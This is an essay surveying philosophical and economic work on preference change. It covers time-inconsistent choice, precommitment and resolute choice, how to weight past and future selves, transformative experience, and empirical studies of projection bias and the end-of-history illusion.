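The two cases differ in what she could have known in March. An agent who revises her credences by conditioning can't expect them to move in a particular direction. Say her credence in March that the jazz will be better is 0.6, and she knows that the second critic will write in June. If she thinks there is an even chance that the review will lower her credence to 0.3, then a favourable review must raise it to 0.9, because the average of her possible later credences has to equal her present one. Spohn, in *Why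 the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, states the general principle that present probabilities are the expectation of one's better-informed future probabilities. If she were certain that the review would lower her credence to 0.3, it would already be 0.3 in March, and she would not pay for the first swap. So a dealer who knows only what she knows can't be sure of selling her both swaps.

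This principle does not apply to tastes. In March she can prefer jazz and be certain that she will prefer opera by June, perhaps because her tastes change this way every year. The dealer can then plan both sales in advance without knowing anything she doesn't.

But she can use the same knowledge to protect herself. If she expects to swap back in June, her choice in March is between opera for nothing and opera for £2, so she will refuse the first swap. She can avoid the loss through foresight, even if her tastes change. If she doesn't foresee the change, she may still lose £2, but she is then no more irrational than the woman who trusted the first critic.

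By refusing, though, she gives up the chance to hear jazz in December, for which she would gladly pay £1 in March. She refuses only because she expects to undo the swap, so she might do better to buy a jazz ticket that nobody can exchange.

### Binding oneself and planning ahead

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, analysed conflicts between a person's present and future wishes that arise because people give less weight to what is further away in time. Suppose an hour's exercise lowers someone's utility by 5 on the day and raises it by 8 the next day, and she counts everything after today at half its value. On Monday, exercising on Tuesday is worth ½ × (−5 + 8) = 1.5 to her, so she plans to do it. On Tuesday it is worth −5 + ½ × 8 = −1, so she stays at home. Strotz showed that only discounting at a constant rate, where each further day of delay reduces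 the value by the same proportion, rules out such reversals. With a constant rate, Wednesday's weight relative to Tuesday's is the same on Monday as it is on Tuesday.

Strotz described two strategies for someone who knows she will later want to abandon her plans. One is precommitment, in which she removes the later option or attaches a penalty to it. He thought this explained why people put money into savings schemes with low returns, and he took his own academic salary over twelve months instead of nine, though he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. The other is consistent planning, in which she picks the best plan among those she will actually carry out. Precommitment gives her more of what she wants now, but Strotz thought people use it sparingly because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will even pay to keep their options open.

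Consistent planning can leave a person worse off by the preferences she holds at every point in time. Suppose the woman in the example can exercise on Monday and Tuesday. Doing both is worth −5 + ½ × (8 − 5 + 8) = 0.5 to her on Monday, 8 − 5 + ½ × 8 = 7 on Tuesday and 8 on Wednesday. Doing neither is worth 0 on all three days. But she will not exercise on Tuesday whatever she did on Monday, and once she knows this, exercising on Monday is worth only −1 to her. She therefore does neither, although on all three days she would prefer doing both. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, gives the corresponding result for spending and saving when a person discounts the near future more steeply than the distant future. He also argues that people rarely plan like this, and that models in which a deliberate planner struggles with a more impulsive part of the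 same mind fit the evidence better.

### The potential addict

Peter Hammond reduced the problem to a two-step decision, which Lotito uses in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* to compare the main strategies. Someone is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. If she tries it, she will later have to choose between stopping while it is still harmless and carrying on until it ruins her health. At first she prefers harmless use to abstaining, and abstaining to addiction. But once she has started, she will prefer carrying on to stopping, and she could know this from the beginning.

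| Strategy | First choice | Second choice | Outcome, by her first ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Try it, planning to stop | Carry on | Addiction (worst) |
| Sophisticated | Refuse | None | Abstaining (second) |
| Resolute | Try it, planning to stop | Stop, as planned | Harmless use (best) |

The naive agent makes each choice by her preferences at the time, without considering what she will prefer later. The sophisticated agent works backwards. She predicts that if she started using a drug she would carry on, so she rules out harmless use as unattainable and chooses between abstaining and addiction. Becker and Murphy's rational addict also looks ahead, but her underlying tastes do not change. The resolute agent, whom Edward McClennen described in 1990, adopts the plan she likes best and follows it, even though she would rather not when the time comes. Unlike someone who precommits,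 she has only her own resolve to stop her from carrying on.

Resolute choice has the best outcome in the table, but only if she keeps her resolution. Suppose harmless use has a utility of 10, abstaining 8 and addiction −50. If she thinks she will keep her resolution with probability *p*, trying the drug has an expected utility of 10*p* − 50(1 − *p*), which exceeds 8 only if *p* is above about 0.97. Few people could be so confident of their willpower under the influence of a drug they have never taken. When less is at stake, as in deciding whether to watch a second episode, she could rely more on resolute choice.

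Spohn points out that resolute choice makes sense only if the same person makes the plan and carries it out. In game theory, one player can't make another player's decisions. If we treat the potential addict's earlier and later selves as separate players, as economists often do, the earlier self can predict what the later self will do but can't bind her just by deciding.

### Agents who want to be steady

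On the usual view, a person acts rationally when she does what she most prefers. The resolute agent would then be irrational to stop, because by then she prefers to carry on. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues instead that we should judge actions by how well they serve a person's more basic desires, such as those for health or money, and that a preference between two options can misrepresent those desires. If the addict still cares most about her health, stopping may serve her desires better even while she prefers the drug. This defence fails if addiction has also changed her basic desires.

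Thoma applies the same idea to a well-known argument that preferences should never run in a circle. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with A, she pays a dealer £1 to swap it for C, then £1 to swap C for B, then £1 to get A back, and has lost £3. The usual conclusion is that she must give up one of the three preferences. Thoma replies that she could keep all three for most purposes. She could save money by refusing one of the swaps, even though she prefers what the dealer is offering, or by changing one preference while the dealer is around.

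According to Thoma, the best objection to these escapes is that they make a person's dispositions to choose unstable, which matters only if the person wants them to be stable over time and across situations. Thoma concludes that the standard requirements of decision theory bind only agents who have this desire. Many people have it, since they make long-term plans and want others to be able to rely on them, but it is a desire like any other, which someone may lack or lose. In the circular case, a short-lived change of preference protects the person from exploitation, whereas in the case of the concert tickets a change of preference led to it.

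### Two identical trees

The strategies in the potential addict's case all use the same information about the agent's options, beliefs and desires at each step. Spohn argues that this information is not enough. He constructs pairs of situations that look identical on a decision tree but seem to call for different choices.

In his first pair of cases, a patient has a disease with probability one half. Treatment has a utility of 2 if he has the disease and −2 if he doesn't. Going untreated has a utility of −10 if he has it and 2 if he doesn't. Without more information, he should take the treatment, because its expected utility is 0, compared with −4 for going untreated. It would be silly to refuse a cheap test that has a one in four chance of showing that he has the disease, has a one in four chance of showing that he doesn't, and is otherwise uninformative.

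Now suppose he has to catch a train that leaves at either 8 or 11, and he can't find out which. Going early and going late have the same utilities as treatment and no treatment. If he doesn't write down both times, there is a one in four chance that by morning he will remember only 8, and a one in four chance that he will remember only 11. Otherwise he will remember both. Spohn says this case has the same decision tree, with the same changes in probability, yet the man should obviously write the times down.

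This pair is less convincing than it looks, because his probabilities on the evening before already distinguish the two situations, provided that we record how likely each later belief is to be true. The test gives a definite answer only when that answer is right, so taking it is worth ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. Forgetting is unrelated to when the train leaves. If he remembers only 11, he will go late, which is worth −4 on average, so not writing down the times is worth ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−4) + ½ × 0 = −1.

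Spohn's other pair of examples concerns tastes, to which this answer doesn't apply. A man is excited by a brochure for a €3,000 holiday. He can resolve to book it in the morning, or sleep on it, with an even chance that he will no longer want it. Later, he is about to walk past hawkers selling €20 trinkets that he doesn't want. He can ignore them, or listen, with an even chance that they will talk him into wanting one. On a decision tree, both are choices between keeping a preference and exposing it to an even chance of reversal. Yet many people would think it wise to sleep on the holiday and ignore the hawkers.

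Spohn suggests that the tree leaves out whether the person regards the later state as better or worse for making the decision. A night's sleep usually improves his judgement, unlike a persistent salesman. Spohn does not think this has to be objective, since someone may have learned to trust his rare moments of excitement more than his sober moods. Cadilhac and colleagues propose to represent it with preferences about what kind of agent to be. A man who wants not to be impulsive then has a reason to wait in the first case and to walk on in the second. This separates the two cases, but such preferences can change too, since the hawkers might persuade him that he ought to be more spontaneous.

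### Whose preferences count

The holiday and the trinket are soon forgotten, but some changes in preference last. Strohmaier and Messerli describe Anne, who now prefers to go on travelling with her partner but thinks that if they had a baby, she would prefer being settled with a child.

Strotz had already seen that economists can't settle such conflicts by telling people to follow their own preferences. "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals", he wrote, and comparing their interests is as hard as comparing those of different people. He suggested trusting a person to plan the rest of her life as long as the plan did not begin for a couple of years, because the pull of the present would then not distort it. That might help someone who keeps postponing her savings, but not Anne, whose present and future preferences would still differ after the baby had grown up. Hargreaves Heap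 (2024), in *What to Do about Preference Change?*, calls preference change a "blind spot" for economics, both in giving advice and in explaining behaviour.

One answer is that only present preferences count. Yoaav Isaacs holds that an agent should maximise expected utility by her current credences and current utilities, so Anne should go on travelling. This fits the idea that rationality is about taking the means to one's ends, since ends an agent has not yet adopted are not hers. Her present preferences may also include some concern for what she will want later, and counting the later preferences separately would then count them twice. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that people sometimes feel no such concern. In their example, Luke values hard work and resents the prospect of wanting to retire and go fishing so much that he saves less to prevent it.

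Brian Hedden goes further in *Reasons without Persons* (2015), arguing that what it is rational for someone to think or do at a given moment depends only on her state of mind at that moment. Her past and future selves have no more authority over her than other people do. On this view, the earlier and later selves of the woman who swaps her concert tickets are like two people in a prisoner's dilemma. Each can act sensibly and the result can still be worse for both, because neither can choose the whole sequence of choices. Hedden can still explain why she should respect a belief she expects to form on better evidence, since she should respect a better-informed friend's belief for the same reason. She has no similar reason to defer to a future taste. But his view also implies that abandoning one's plans every hour is not in itself irrational, which people who value steadiness will find hard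 to accept.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested that Anne should consult her preferences about preferences by asking whether she wants to become someone who would rather have a child. Harry Frankfurt's example of an addict who wants the drug but wishes he did not shows why such second-order preferences might deserve priority. But someone may want to be the kind of person who loves family life and still be miserable after becoming one. Motherhood could also change Anne's second-order preferences, and she would then have to ask which of those should count.

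### Weighting past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should treat their past, present and future selves as a group and take a weighted average of their utilities. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, Anne's past self, who dreamed of a family, has a weight of 0.1, her present self has 0.6 and her future self has 0.3.

| | Weight | Settling down | Travelling |
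|---|---|---|---|
| Past Anne | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Present Anne | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Future Anne | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Travelling has the higher average, as it would with any weight above one half for present Anne. But suppose there are two equally likely future Annes, one who would value settling down at 2 and one who would value it at 5. They split the weight of 0.3 equally, and the average for settling down becomes 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.85. Anne should then have the child, although her present preferences have not changed.

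Pettigrew bases each self's weight largely on how closely it is connected to the present self. Anne owes something to her past self, who saved and worked so that she could afford a family. A future self counts for more if it shares more of her memories, beliefs and values. Pettigrew thinks someone who ignores these connections will feel alienated from her own decisions, like a student who despises money but studies business because he expects to care about money later.

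This last consideration means that the more an experience would change Anne's values, the less weight her changed self gets. Awkwardly, Pettigrew's method therefore comes closest to relying on present preferences alone when her present and future preferences conflict most.

The averages also depend on comparing utilities between selves. The unit of utility is arbitrary, so we could write Anne's later utilities as 6 and 3 instead of 2 and 1 without changing her later ranking. Yet with those numbers in the first table, settling down would have the higher average, 2.6 to 2.2. Pettigrew replies that a person understands her own past and future selves much better than she understands other people, which makes the comparison easier. Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that memory is good enough for this. Many mothers remember *that* childbirth was painful but not how the pain felt, and people are also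 unreliable at recalling how much they valued an experience at the time.

Anne's future preferences also depend on what she chooses, because each choice would tend to make her approve of it. If she goes on travelling, she may later be glad of it and value travelling at 2 instead of 1. The average for travelling then rises to 1.9, again higher than the 1.85 for settling down.

Strohmaier and Messerli still consider Pettigrew's approach more promising than the others. Their main worry is that strict rationality puts few limits on the weights, so Anne could reach either answer by choosing weights that favor it. To narrow the range of weights, Pettigrew appeals to what is reasonable, including moral considerations that decision theory usually leaves out. People will disagree about these as much as they do about whether to have children.

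### When the later utilities are unknown

All these calculations assume that Anne can put a number on what motherhood would be worth to her. L. A. Paul argues that she can't, because having a first child is usually a transformative experience. Without that number, Anne can't calculate the expected utility of having a child. Paul adds that average survey responses from parents don't tell Anne how *she* would find motherhood, and suggests that she instead ask whether she wants to discover what it is like. Strohmaier and Messerli object that choosing on this basis doesn't meet Paul's own requirement that an authentic choice rest on imagining the outcome from the inside.

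Pettigrew answers Paul by treating the unknown utility as another uncertain quantity. If 40 per cent of parents who were once much like Anne give parenthood a utility of 2, and 60 per cent give it 4, its expected utility for her is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. Isaacs objects that this averages numbers from different people's scales, a difficulty that also arises when comparing the utilities of Anne's present and future selves.

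On Kevin Reuter and Messerli's approach, a person can sometimes choose without knowing how good an experience will be. Suppose Anne gives a weight of 0.4 to what her partner wants, 0.35 to money and 0.25 to what the experience would be like. Her partner wants a child, and money favours neither side. Having a child then scores 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575 before the experience is counted. Remaining childless scores 0.175, and would reach only 0.425 if the experience counted entirely against having a child, so Anne can decide without knowing what it would be like. When Reuter and Messerli asked people how much such considerations mattered to them, most gave the experience too little weight to prevent a decision, and parents and non-parents gave similar weights. Vladimir Chituc and colleagues found the same order of importance, but argue that people play down the experience because it is hard to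 evaluate, not because they care less about it.

### How well people foresee their own changes

Paul's argument implies that people should be especially bad at predicting how they will feel after a transformative event. Strohmaier and Messerli cite Mathony and Messerli's review of forecasting studies, which found that people mispredicted their happiness about as often for ordinary events as for transformative ones. However, happiness is only part of what Paul means by the value of an experience, and someone could predict her happiness correctly without foreseeing what she would come to care about.

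In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported that people underestimate how much they will change. They asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. At every age, people said they had changed more in the past ten years than they expected to in the next ten. In one study, people would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band ten years from now, but only $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier. The researchers called this the "end of history illusion", because people seemed to think they had just become who they would always be.

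Critics have objected that the main comparison was between what some people remembered and what others predicted, so the gap could arise because people exaggerate how much they used to differ. People may also have reason to predict little change even if they expect a lot. Someone who rates her love of adventure at 5 out of 10, and thinks it equally likely to be 3 or 7 in ten years, may answer 5 when asked for her future rating. Like a Bayesian's credence, her rating could move a long way in either direction, but its expected value is its current value. This would explain the concert prices less easily, since a taste for a favourite band has more room to fall than to rise.

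Evidence of a different kind comes from tastes that change in a known direction. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin argued in 2003 that people usually know which way their tastes will move but underestimate how far. They called this projection bias and represented it as

predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state,

where α is 0 for someone who predicts perfectly and 1 for someone who expects to feel exactly as she does now. Suppose a hungry shopper would get a utility of 10 from a cake now but only 2 tomorrow after dinner. If her α is 0.25, she predicts 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4, and may buy a cake for tomorrow that she will hardly want.

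Purchases made in unusual weather offer a test outside the laboratory. Michael Conlin, O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang studied catalogue orders for cold-weather clothing and equipment. They estimated that customers were about 4 per cent more likely to return an item if the temperature was 30°F lower on the day they ordered it. This suggests that some people bought a coat because they were cold that day and overestimated how much they would want it later. Meghan Busse and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 40 million car sales. Buyers were more likely to choose a convertible in warm, sunny weather and a four-wheel drive in snow, though they would own the car year-round. Busse and colleagues note that the weather may instead have drawn buyers' attention to certain features of a car, which would not require a mistake about future tastes.

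A coat is worth more in the cold even to someone whose fundamental preferences never change, so these studies mainly show that people mispredict how circumstances will affect a thing's value. But the same error could undermine the potential addict's planning. Suppose that while sober she prefers stopping to carrying on by 10 units, but once she has started she will prefer carrying on by 6. With an α of 0.5, she predicts that she will favour stopping by 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. She looks ahead as the sophisticated agent does, tries the drug because she expects to stop, and becomes addicted.
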